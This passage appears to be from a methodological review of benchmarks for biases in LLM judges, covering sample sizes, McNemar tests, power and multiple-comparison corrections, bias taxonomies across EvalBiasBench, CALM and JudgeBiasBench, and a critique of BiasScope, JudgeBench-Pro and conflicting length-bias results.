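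With 24 results per judge, the *z*-test gives *p* = 0.0015 for that gap, and with 12 it gives *p* = 0.025. If each judge gave the same verdict on an item in both orders, the gap is five items, and the exact McNemar test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0625. GPT-4o may well be better at nested instructions, but 12 items are barely enough to show it, even with a gap of over 40 points.

The number of results matters even more when the gap is smaller. On content continuation, Park and colleagues' judge scored 95.8% and Auto-J scored 70.8%. A *z*-test of this difference gives *p* = 0.02 with 24 results for each judge and *p* = 0.10 with 12.

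Ignoring the pairing usually makes differences look less certain than they are, while counting each item twice makes them look more certain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five language models on four standard tests. An unpaired calculation typically gave a required number of questions 2.15 times that of a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.) The two problems in the EvalBiasBench comparison therefore partly offset each other, by an unknown amount.

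The other test is whether a score differs from random guessing. Llama 3 70B got 18 of 24 verdicts right on familiar knowledge, and a binomial test gives *p* = 0.023. Nine items out of 12 would give 0.146. Counting all 24 verdicts is somewhat justified here, because a judge that guessed at random would give independent verdicts in the two orders. But ruling out random guessing shows little about accuracy. A judge that gets the same nine items right and three wrong in both orders is clearly not guessing, yet it might get only half of a larger set right. A judge that always chooses the first answer isn't guessing either, but this test could never detect it because it would get exactly half the verdicts right.

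### What a dozen items can show

Small sets can still support strong conclusions when the results are extreme. PandaLM and Llama 2 70B got none of the 17 length items right in either order. If a judge's true accuracy on such items were 20%, the chance of 17 failures in a row would be 0.8¹⁷, or about 2%. More generally, when something happens in none of *n* items, a 95% upper limit on its true rate is

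$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 16% for 17 items. A stricter two-sided interval gives 19.5%, so either way the true accuracy of these two judges on such items is below about 20%.

The same table shows beyond reasonable doubt that GPT-4o was better than PandaLM on length. GPT-4o got 31 of 34 verdicts right, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 14 items. PandaLM was wrong in both orders on all of those items. Fourteen differences, all in the same direction, give *p* = 0.0001.

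The full set of 80 items also supports a conclusion about training. Park and colleagues' judge scored 85.0%, compared with 66.3% for a version trained without the counterexamples. If both judges gave consistent verdicts across orders, the gap is 15 items. The evidence is weakest if the two never failed the same item, so that only the first judge was right on 27 items and only the second on 12. Even then, *p* is about 0.025.

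A single clear failure can refute a claim that a judge is immune to a bias, provided the label is right and the bias caused the failure, but no number of successes can prove immunity. GPT-4o got all 12 content-continuation items right, but by the formula above, it might still fail up to 22% of such items. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 items without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

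Small sets also make it hard to show that a remedy works on a judge that is already good. In Sethi's study of methods for correcting wrong answers, the model had got only 4 of 60 maths problems wrong, so a method that fixed all four and introduced no new errors would have reached only *p* = 0.125. Sethi recommends counting the errors before running such an experiment. GPT-4o gave at most three wrong verdicts on each of five of the six bias types in EvalBiasBench, so even a perfect debiasing method could not have produced a significant improvement on any of those five.

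### Planning the number of items

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer one to the other. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test will detect with that power.

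For paired comparisons, it depends on the number of items *n* and on the share *d* of items on which exactly one judge is right. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, items on which both judges are right or both are wrong carry no information about which is better. An approximate formula for the minimum detectable difference δ, and the same formula solved for *n*, are

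$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 5-point gap between two judges that disagree on 15% of items requires about 470 items (*n* = 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025). Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed.

A pilot run is the best way to estimate *d*. Without one, the judges' accuracy gives a rough estimate. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of items if their errors are unrelated, and on 16% if the correlation between their results is 0.5. The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power. Its last two columns correct for testing several bias types, as explained below.

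| True gap between judges | Items on which exactly one is right | Items needed, one bias type | Items needed per type, six types | Items needed per type, twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 2,940 | 4,540 | 5,150 |
| 3 points | 15% | 1,310 | 2,020 | 2,290 |
| 5 points | 15% | 470 | 730 | 820 |
| 10 points | 15% | 120 | 180 | 210 |
| 5 points | 30% | 940 | 1,450 | 1,650 |
| 10 points | 30% | 240 | 360 | 410 |
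| 20 points | 30% | 60 | 90 | 100 |

The smallest item counts in the table are slightly too low. In Kotawala's simulations, the exact test had about 3 percentage points less power than the approximate one. A benchmark that reports BSR also needs more items than the table lists, because BSR counts only verdicts that were correct at first. For a judge that starts at 75% accuracy, it needs a third more.

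Other estimates are similar. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, under assumptions equivalent to about 11% disagreement, and suggests that a new test have at least 1,000. Soumik compared ways of prompting a judge on 400 pairs and estimated that the minimum detectable difference was 4 to 5 points. This fits the formula if 10% to 12% of verdicts differ.

With 12 items, the formula no longer applies because the six-item minimum determines the detectable gap. Even if every difference favours the better judge, the true gap has to be about 58 points for the exact test to detect it 80% of the time. With the 17 length items, the gap has to be about 43 points. At 15% disagreement, the detectable gap is about 12 points for all 80 items together and 5 to 6 points for the 291 to 500 items per type in JudgeBiasBench.

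The same calculation applies to one judge tested with and without a bias. On JudgeBiasBench, adding a bias turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct judgments wrong and 291 of its wrong judgments correct. The net loss is only 2.1% of items, but McNemar's test gives *p* ≈ 0.0003. A set of 80 items would be too small to detect a loss of this size.

Running the judge several times on each item helps only if its verdicts vary between runs. If they don't, the test needs new items. In one of Miller's examples, averaging ten answers to each of 198 questions instead of taking one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

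A comparison with low power can mislead even when it finds a difference, and when it finds none, the true difference may still be large. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. An earlier version, with three judges from one company, found no effect on factuality tasks, but a larger study with 24 judges didn't support that conclusion. On preference tasks, 13 of 20 judges had too few usable results to detect an effect as large as the one measured.

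If a small test finds a significant difference, it probably exaggerates its size. Card and colleagues explain that when power is low, only unusually large observed gaps are statistically significant. Suppose the true gap between two judges is 20 points. On 12 items, the observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the size of the gap by a factor of at least 2.5. Some significant results may also favour the worse judge.

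### Testing many bias types

If a judge is tested on six bias types at the 0.05 threshold and no real difference exists on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With twelve types it is 46%. Park and colleagues' judge can be compared with the 12 other generative judges on six types and the total, which makes 84 comparisons. If all the judges were equally good, about four of these would be significant by chance.

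The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six types, the threshold becomes 0.0083, and the exact McNemar test then needs eight differences in one direction instead of six, which is a gap of 67 points on 12 items. The correction is less of a problem on a large benchmark. Six tests raise the number of items needed for 80% power by about 54%, and twelve raise it by about 75%. Kotawala calculates that 40 tests would require 2.11 times as many items as a single test.

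Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. No correction is needed if the researchers choose a single bias type before seeing any results.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o's low score on empty-reference items. If its true accuracy on them were 86.9%, the same as its overall score, it would get 7 or fewer of 13 right about 0.4% of the time. The lowest of the six scores would stand out whichever it was, so this probability should be multiplied by about six, which gives about 2%. GPT-4o is therefore probably weaker on these items, though 13 items are too few to show exactly how much weaker.

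*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies these methods on a larger scale to search for biases that models do not mention. It uses McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction and reports minimum detectable effects. The search found 52 biases averaging 3.4 points, but only 35 have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The other 17 intervals probably include zero because they were calculated with a method for two independent groups, which makes them wider than the paired data require.

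### What more items leave uncorrected

The planning table assumes that the items are unrelated, but many machine-made items are variants of the same question. Qiu measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made by changing the details of templates. The standard deviation of a model's score from sample to sample was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

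Soumik's first 200 pairs share 50 questions. If the correlation between results on the same question were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9, and the pairs would give as much information as about 105 unrelated ones. Miller recommends calculating standard errors that allow for groups of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is unreliable when there are few groups, and Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results instead.

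A comparison of two judges depends on the correlation between the differences in their results, which can be much stronger for some pairs of judges than for others. When Kotawala grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro, a large knowledge test, by subject, the number of questions needed to compare two models 6.6 points apart rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. A bias benchmark could have the same problem if one judge is more biased than another only on coding questions.

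Wrong labels and other construction faults are worse, because adding items doesn't reduce their effect. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and a judge's true accuracy is 90%. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the wrong labels, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. Adding items narrows the interval around 86% instead of 90%. A typical interval would run from 77% to 92% with 80 items, which includes the true accuracy, but from 85.0% to 86.9% with 5,000 items, which excludes it.

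### When a small set is enough

The case for small sets rests on the fact that some items are more informative than others. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, models the chance that judge *l* gets item *i* right as

$$P_{il} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i\theta_l - \beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is the judge's ability, β reflects the item's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item provides α²*P*(1 − *P*) of information about ability, which is greatest when the judge has an even chance of getting the item right. At the same discrimination, an item with a 50% chance of success is worth about five items with a 95% chance. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) similarly notes that discriminating items are most useful when their difficulty matches the model's ability.

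A dozen well-chosen items could therefore be as informative as several dozen ordinary ones, but the best choice depends on the judge. In EvalBiasBench, the length items were too hard to distinguish PandaLM from a slightly better or worse judge, and the content-continuation items were too easy to do the same for GPT-4o.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory to shrink existing tests. They used many models' results on every question to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it required. They then grouped similar questions and kept one from each group, weighted by the group's share of the test. A new model answers only these questions, and the fitted formula predicts its results on the rest. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, their best method estimated models' full scores with an average error of under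 2 points. For a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average.

The method requires complete results from earlier models on a large set of questions, a formula that fits those results, and new models that fail in similar ways to the old ones. Polo and colleagues warn that a simpler method, grouping questions by earlier models' successes and failures, can become unreliable when models change. EvalBiasBench does not clearly meet any of these conditions, since it has results from only 18 judges and its 80 items do not represent a larger set. JudgeBiasBench would be a better candidate because a subset could stand in for its 4,504 items, although the estimate would reflect any faults in the full benchmark.

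Careful selection may not be necessary. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a method that chooses items almost at random, using the results of as few as five models. It did better than more elaborate methods when few earlier results were available, and about as well as the best of them when there were hundreds or thousands. But accurate overall scores don't guarantee a correct ranking of similar models, so *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures how far apart two models' scores must be on the full test before a subset reliably ranks them correctly.

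Partial pooling is a different approach, which uses results on all the bias types to improve the estimate for each one. Bowyer and colleagues describe a suitable model for groups of questions. If a judge's overall accuracy is θ and it gets *k* of *n* items of one type right, the pooled estimate for that type is

$$\frac{k + d\theta}{n + d}$$

where *d* (not the share of disagreements above) is larger when accuracy varies less between types. With *d* = 10, GPT-4o's 12 out of 12 on content continuation becomes 94%, a more believable figure than 100%. But its 50% on empty-reference items becomes 66%, even though that weakness is probably real. Pooling works best when the bias types resemble one another, and six types provide little evidence about how similar they are.

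## Which biases the lists include and miss

Adding items to a benchmark makes its measurements more precise, but it can't reveal a bias that the benchmark never tests. EvalBiasBench lists six bias types, and CALM and JudgeBiasBench list twelve each. These 30 entries cover about 21 distinct types. The table groups them by the feature that might sway a judge and gives each benchmark's own name for each one.

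| Feature | EvalBiasBench | CALM | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | Verbosity | Length |
| Citations | Part of concreteness | Authority | Authority |
| Numbers and technical terms | Part of concreteness | – | Concreteness |
| Answer order | – | Position | Position |
| Claimed majority opinion | – | Bandwagon | Bandwagon |
| Emotional tone | – | Sentiment | Sentiment |
| Author's identity | – | Diversity | Gender, race |
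| Formatting | – | – | Beauty |
| Confident tone | – | – | Assertiveness |
| Agreement with the user | – | – | Sycophancy |
| A phrase suggesting second thoughts | – | – | Superficial reflection |
| Names of well-known models | – | Compassion fade | – |
| Irrelevant remark about the author | – | Distraction | – |
| Judge's own writing | – | Self-enhancement | – |
| News that an answer was revised | – | Refinement-aware | – |
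| Step-by-step reasoning by the judge | – | Chain-of-thought | – |
| Right result from bad reasoning | – | Fallacy oversight | – |
| Familiar facts or phrases | Familiar knowledge | – | – |
| Invented content where the input is missing | Empty reference | – | – |
| Continuing a text instead of doing the task | Content continuation | – | – |
| Obeying a request inside the text | Nested instruction | – | – |

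Zhou and colleagues describe their twelve bias types as twice the coverage of EvalBiasBench. Their list is twice as long, but it omits four of EvalBiasBench's six types and keeps only length and concreteness.

Some of the extra types also come from splitting older ones. EvalBiasBench puts citations, numbers and technical terms under concreteness, while JudgeBiasBench divides them between authority and concreteness. CALM's single identity type includes remarks that an answer's author is black, female, gay, a refugee or HIV-positive. JudgeBiasBench has two identity types, gender and race, but they cover fewer groups.

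One of CALM's twelve bias types measures whether judges become more accurate when told to solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers. All six judges improved, by 0.8% to 7.0% of their original accuracy. This is hardly a bias, because an instruction that improves a judge's reasoning is not an irrelevant feature.

The four bias types missing from JudgeBiasBench mostly concern wrong answers that do a different task from the one requested. Zhou and colleagues group everything in EvalBiasBench with tone and formatting as "superficial quality", which hides the difference between doing the wrong task and differing in style.

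Omitting a bias from a benchmark can change how effective a remedy appears. Park and colleagues merged an existing reward model with one trained partly on their counterexamples to common biases. Accuracy on length items rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, but accuracy on familiar knowledge items fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. JudgeBiasBench could detect the improvement but not the fall, whose true size is uncertain because it was measured on only 12 items.

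Results on one list may not carry over to the other. Zhou and colleagues trained the same reward model on three datasets with the same training objective. Its bias sensitivity rate was 33.3% with ordinary preference data, 29.6% when they added Park and colleagues' counterexamples, and 14.4% with examples that targeted JudgeBiasBench's twelve bias types.

### The dispute over familiar knowledge and fallacy oversight

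Zhou and colleagues classify familiar knowledge and fallacy oversight as judge errors. This matters because a more capable model should make fewer errors, while a bias may need training aimed at it.

However, their example of fallacy oversight, in which the wrong answer gives 7 as the square root of 36, doesn't fit Ye and colleagues' definition, because a judge that ignored bad reasoning and looked only at the final result would reject 7. In Ye and colleagues' example, both answers correctly conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but one compares 0.8 with 0.11 and the other argues that 3.8 is larger because it has fewer digits.

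This could be called a bias because the judge's mistakes tend to favour answers with the right final line. But a correct result is part of an answer's quality, not an irrelevant feature, so it may be more accurate to say that the judge gives one part of quality too much weight.

CALM's results can't settle the question. Its judges kept between 91.7% and 98.5% of their verdicts on this test, which CALM counts as robustness. But the test adds fallacies to the better answer's reasoning, so a judge that overlooked all of them would keep every verdict and get a perfect score. The judges may have missed most of the fallacies, or the fallacies may have been too mild to make the better answer worse than the other one.

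Errors involving familiar knowledge could also be classed as either bias or simple error. The judge's mistakes lean predictably towards the well-known idiom or fact, which suggests bias, but they may also come from misunderstanding the instruction or the answer, which suggests simple error.

Stronger models do better on these items, but that doesn't show whether failures on them reflect error or bias. Llama 3 8B scored 58.3%, Llama 3 70B 75.0% and GPT-4o 95.8%. Their scores on length items rose even more steeply, from 23.5% to 61.8% and 91.2%, and nobody disputes that length is a bias.

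A better test would compare two equally wrong answers, only one of which is familiar. For the sentence about being shy and keeping the ice there, one answer could explain the idiom of breaking the ice, and the other could say that the speaker was guarding a bag of ice. If a judge consistently chose the familiar answer across many such pairs, lack of knowledge alone would not explain the pattern. People would first have to confirm that the answers were equally wrong, which may be difficult.

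### Three biases that Park and colleagues rejected

Park and colleagues tested and rejected several guesses about what judges prefer, including formatted answers, answers that repeat words from the instruction, and friendly answers. The paper shows one example of each.

- **Formatting.** The task is to propose an alternative to a wasteful food delivery system. The good answer proposes central collection points, while the bad one lists general ways to reduce food waste in bullet points.
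- **Word overlap.** The task is to calculate the area of a triangle with base 5 cm and height 6 cm. The good answer is just "15cm²", and the bad one is a full sentence that repeats "the area of the triangle" but gives 30.
- **Friendliness.** The task is to sort four fruits alphabetically. The bad answer begins with a cheerful "Sure!" and then puts grape before apple.

Later work has revived at least two of these ideas. Zhou and colleagues name formatting, length and position among the most persistent biases. Lai and colleagues report both a formatting bias and an "exact match bias", a preference for answers that copy the wording of the source text. The biases on the later lists that are closest to friendliness are sentiment and sycophancy, but a cheerful tone is different from agreement with the user.

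The disagreement over formatting is unlikely to come from a difference in judges, because both studies tested GPT-3.5, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, though perhaps not in identical versions. On JudgeBiasBench, formatting reversed between 41% and 62% of these three judges' originally correct verdicts.

A more plausible reason is that Park and colleagues tried too few examples, though they do not report how many they tried for each rejected hypothesis. Suppose that formatting misleads a judge on 20% of items and the judge makes no other mistakes. On ten examples, the judge would have a 38% chance of making at most one mistake, which could easily look like no effect.

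Test design probably matters too. Many of Park and colleagues' wrong answers contain a clear mistake, such as an area of 30 instead of 15, and good formatting may not outweigh it. JudgeBiasBench starts with ordinary pairs of answers that may be much closer in quality, and changes the formatting of both. A moderate preference for formatting would therefore change more verdicts there.

The rejected formatting example also has a length problem. The bulleted answer has 132 words and the good one 58, a ratio of about 2.3, which exceeds the limit that Park and colleagues later set to reduce the influence of length. Even if a judge had failed on this pair, that would have been little evidence of a bias toward bullet points. Park and colleagues seem to have rejected formatting because their examples were poorly suited to detecting the bias, not because their judges lacked it.

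### How BiasScope looks for new biases

BiasScope, the method that Lai and colleagues developed, searches for biases automatically instead of relying on researchers' guesses. It starts with a library of seven known types: length, position, authority, compassion fade, fallacy oversight, sentiment and refinement-aware bias. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, does most of the work. Each round has five steps:

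1. The teacher picks a bias from the library at random for each pair in RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer to include it.
2. The judge under study compares the answers and explains its verdicts.
3. When a verdict is wrong, the judge has to defend it in more detail, which may reveal more about the cause.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names and defines any bias that it finds, and merges those that seem to be the same.
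5. The teacher adds each remaining candidate to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one objectively correct answer each. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library.

The process stops after four rounds, or earlier if it finds nothing new. Lai and colleagues applied it to seven fairly small open models. The last column of the table shows the judge's average error rate across all the biases that BiasScope kept.

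| Judge | Original error rate | Biases kept | Average error rate with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 48 | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 45.3% | 19 | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 41 | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 27 | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 29 | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 19 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 14 | 42.7% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges have fewer biases. But the number of biases found also depends on how many candidate biases the search produces and how easily they pass the test.

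### A test that chance can pass

BiasScope keeps a candidate if the judge's error rate rises by any amount. Suppose a candidate has no effect, but rewriting the answers changes 60 of the judge's 620 verdicts, with each change equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The error rate will rise about 45% of the time, fall just as often, and otherwise stay the same. Of 40 such candidates, about 18 would pass. With a one-sided significance test at the 0.05 level, only about two would.

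The detailed results for Qwen3-8B include a likely example. BiasScope kept "moral licensing", here meaning accepting harmful advice because it comes with ethical warnings. The judge's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts. When Lai and colleagues measured the judge on the original pairs again in later rounds, its error rate was also 37.1%, so moral licensing would have failed the test against that baseline.

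Most of the other results for this judge are too large to dismiss as chance. If a fifth of its verdicts changed, an increase of about 4 percentage points would be statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 14 biases exceed this threshold, and formatting comes close at 3.9 points. One of the ten is length bias, which was in the library from the start.

A significant increase still doesn't show that the named feature caused it. The teacher is a stronger model than any of the judges, and its rewrite may make a wrong answer more persuasive in ways unrelated to the bias. BiasScope has no neutral rewrites for comparison, but Lai and colleagues checked whether rewriting had turned wrong answers into right ones. The share of pairs in which both answers reached the same result rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, so accidental corrections can explain little of the larger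 increases.

Length is a more serious concern. In a separate check on RewardBench, rewriting answers to add various biases raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues truncated the rewritten answers to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Truncation removed about 90% of the average increase, but Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because the error rates stayed above the original ones. Cutting off the end of an answer can also make it less convincing, so the 90% figure probably overstates the effect of length.

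### Why the weakest judge has the most biases

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with 48 biases, was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than guessing. A judge like this gives BiasScope many wrong verdicts to explain, and each explanation can suggest another candidate bias. If its verdicts also change easily with wording, useless candidates have nearly an even chance of passing.

Its average error rate rose by 4.5 points, partly because of the selection. If 40% of the verdicts changed at random on each test, the candidates that happened to pass would show an average increase of about 2 points. The observed increase is larger, so some of the 48 biases, or rewriting in general, probably had a real effect.

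The number of biases BiasScope finds is a poor measure of how biased a judge is, because it also depends on the teacher model and the amount of data. For Llama 3.1 8B, BiasScope found 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. In one round on a different data set, the count for Mistral-7B rose from 12 with a quarter of the data to 27 with all of it. The judge's accuracy doesn't determine the count alone either. InternLM3-8B was wrong more often than Mistral-7B, but BiasScope found fewer than half as many biases in it.

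Many of the names also overlap, even though the teacher is supposed to merge similar ones. Qwen3-8B has an "educational value bias" and an "educational bias", plus separate biases for elaboration, explanation and information. All five describe a preference for more detail. Qwen2.5-1.5B has both a "simplification bias" and a "complexity bias". The model may prefer simple answers for some questions and complex answers for others, or both candidates may pass because any rewrite by the teacher helps the wrong answer.

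Some of the discovered biases are judge errors by Zhou and colleagues' definition. "Numerical bias" includes calculation mistakes, and "algorithm misidentification bias" means mistaking one algorithm for another. Others resemble types that JudgeBiasBench leaves out. "Familiarity bias" is close to familiar knowledge, and "fictional information bias", a preference for invented details when the requested information isn't available, is close to empty reference. The automatic search started from a different list and arrived at similar types, which is some evidence that these types are worth testing.

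The search is less suited to biases that don't appear in a judge's explanations. Lai and colleagues also ran one round on three judges with a library of five social biases, including gender stereotypes and reactions to names. Few of the biases it found were social, and the researchers suggest that judges are largely unaffected by such biases. But if a judge marked down an answer because of a name, its explanation might give another reason, and the teacher would have little evidence of the bias. Adding each social bias to the answers and measuring the change directly would be a better test.

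Lai and colleagues offer further evidence that the discovered biases are useful. They rewrote the worse answers in a set of preference data to include these biases, then trained Mistral-7B on the modified data. The model's error rate on RewardBench was 13.3%, compared with 20.6% after training on the unmodified data and 14.3% without extra training. The rewritten answers therefore make good training material, but any set of more persuasive wrong answers might have helped.

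### JudgeBench-Pro

To build JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues rewrote the worse answer in each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs once for each of ten biases, which gave 6,200 variants. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. Four annotators then removed 163 in which the two answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

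| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Three of the five judges did worse than guessing. These error rates don't measure the effect of bias alone, because the filter kept only items that another judge, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged. The filter also didn't require Qwen3-32B to have judged the original pair correctly. If the model misjudged 50 original pairs in both orders and still did so after every rewrite, those pairs alone would contribute 500 variants.

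Lai and colleagues say that annotators confirmed that bias had caused the mistakes, but the procedure they describe mainly checks whether one answer is right and the other wrong. This check makes the labels more trustworthy but doesn't identify why a judge failed. Running Qwen3-32B on the original pairs and dropping those it already misjudged would separate many of the other errors from those caused by bias.

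All ten biases were found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge that performed close to chance. Lai and colleagues take the high error rates of much larger judges as a sign that biases found in a small model apply to others too. This may be true, but the filtering by Qwen3-32B could also explain those error rates. Error rates on all 6,200 variants would be better evidence.

### Rating scales and single answers

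Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reported a bias type that is on none of the three lists. They asked judges to score answers on an ordinary scale, where 5 means excellent, and again on a reversed scale, where 1 means excellent. The descriptions of each level stayed the same. A reversed score *s* converts back to the ordinary scale as

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

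so a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same score either way.

Unlike Lai and colleagues, they allowed for ordinary inconsistency by repeating the test on the normal scale. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on the repeat but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a gap of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave the same score 81.9% of the time after the reversal, but its gap was only 4.2 points because it was less consistent on the repeat. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the gap was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30.

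The direction of the scale is irrelevant to an answer's quality. But Kim and colleagues' measure counts every changed score, whether it went up or down. An unusual scale may confuse some judges, which would be closer to judge error than to a systematic preference for certain numbers. Averaging the two scores after conversion improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though usually only slightly.

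A benchmark that only has judges pick the better of two answers can't detect this bias, because the judges give no scores. Park and colleagues leave single-answer scoring out of their study, and CALM uses it for only two of its twelve bias types. Comparisons of more than two answers also get little attention. Ye and colleagues found that most of their judges kept fewer than half of their verdicts when the order of three or four answers changed, although agreement by chance is also lower with more choices.

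### Images, subjects and languages

Judges that score answers about images can have biases that text-only lists don't cover. *MM-JudgeBias* tests 26 judges on 1,804 samples and nine bias types. Five types involve changes that should lower a score, such as removing the question or swapping the picture for an unrelated one, and the other four involve changes that should not affect it, such as adding a random picture to a text-only task.

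The tests with missing inputs resemble EvalBiasBench's empty-reference items. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91% of the possible amount when a black image replaced the picture, but by only 28% when the question was missing. Empty-reference bias therefore still affects newer judges, and its absence from JudgeBiasBench is a gap.

Bias can also vary by subject. In BiasScope's tests, the added biases raised error rates by an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.5 points in reasoning. The judges had originally made fewer mistakes in mathematics, so there were more correct verdicts for the biases to overturn. CALM can't show such differences for most of its bias types because it tests each on only one kind of data. For example, it adds padding to mathematics and science answers, but invented citations to answers from general preference data.

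None of the three lists includes a bias related to the answer's language. A judge might favour an English answer over an equally good Korean one. Testing this would require translations that native speakers consider equally good. A judge might also react more strongly to length in one language than in another. To test this, researchers could repeat an existing length test in each language, with neutral rewrites to separate the effect of length from that of rewriting.

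## Why benchmarks rank biases and judges differently

Two studies can disagree even about a bias they both test. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of the 21 judges they ran on MT-Bench. Soumik had tested five of the same judges a year earlier and found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found more position bias than Soumik did.

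| Judge | Length, Norman and colleagues (correlation) | Length, Soumik (signed score) | Position, Norman and colleagues | Position, Soumik | Markdown, Soumik (signed score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 0.057 | at most 0.04 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 0.002 | at most 0.04 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 0.125 | at most 0.04 | +0.72 |
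| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.045 | at most 0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 0.008 | at most 0.04 | +0.68 |

The different statistics can't explain the gap in length bias. Llama's +0.44 means that, leaving ties aside, it chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs and the shorter one in 28%. If the length differences followed a bell curve and its choices depended only on which answer was longer, this would give a correlation of about 0.35. Under the same assumptions, the largest correlation among the 21 judges, 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, would mean choosing the longer answer about 50.6% of the time.

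Chance explains only part of the gap. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for Llama's score runs from roughly +0.19 to +0.69, and Pro's is similar. Flash's interval barely includes zero.

### Correlations that are too close to zero

Norman and colleagues measured how verdicts correlate with differences in answer length by showing judges each of 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders. Even if a judge ignored length, a correlation estimated from that many comparisons would typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. All 21 published values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges saw the same answers, so their chance errors should be similar, but it is still odd that none was further from zero.

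It is also odd because the answers are natural ones from models of very different ability. If the better answers in such a set tend to be a little longer or shorter, any competent judge's verdicts should correlate with length, even if the judge has no length bias.

A mismatch in how the two orders were combined could produce these numbers. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer, and answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y. With X first, the length difference is +100 and the first answer wins. With Y first, the difference is −100 and the second answer wins, so length and verdict agree perfectly. But if the analysis records the second verdict as a win for X while still measuring length by position, X wins once at +100 and once at −100, and the correlation is zero. Only verdicts that changed with the order would affect the correlation, which would make all the correlations tiny.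 This is a guess, because Norman and colleagues give the formula but don't say how they coded ties or matched verdicts to lengths after the swap.

They conclude that validation of judges should "no longer foreground verbosity bias" under standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. The correlations only weakly support that advice until somebody can reproduce them from the individual verdicts.

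### Soumik's corrections

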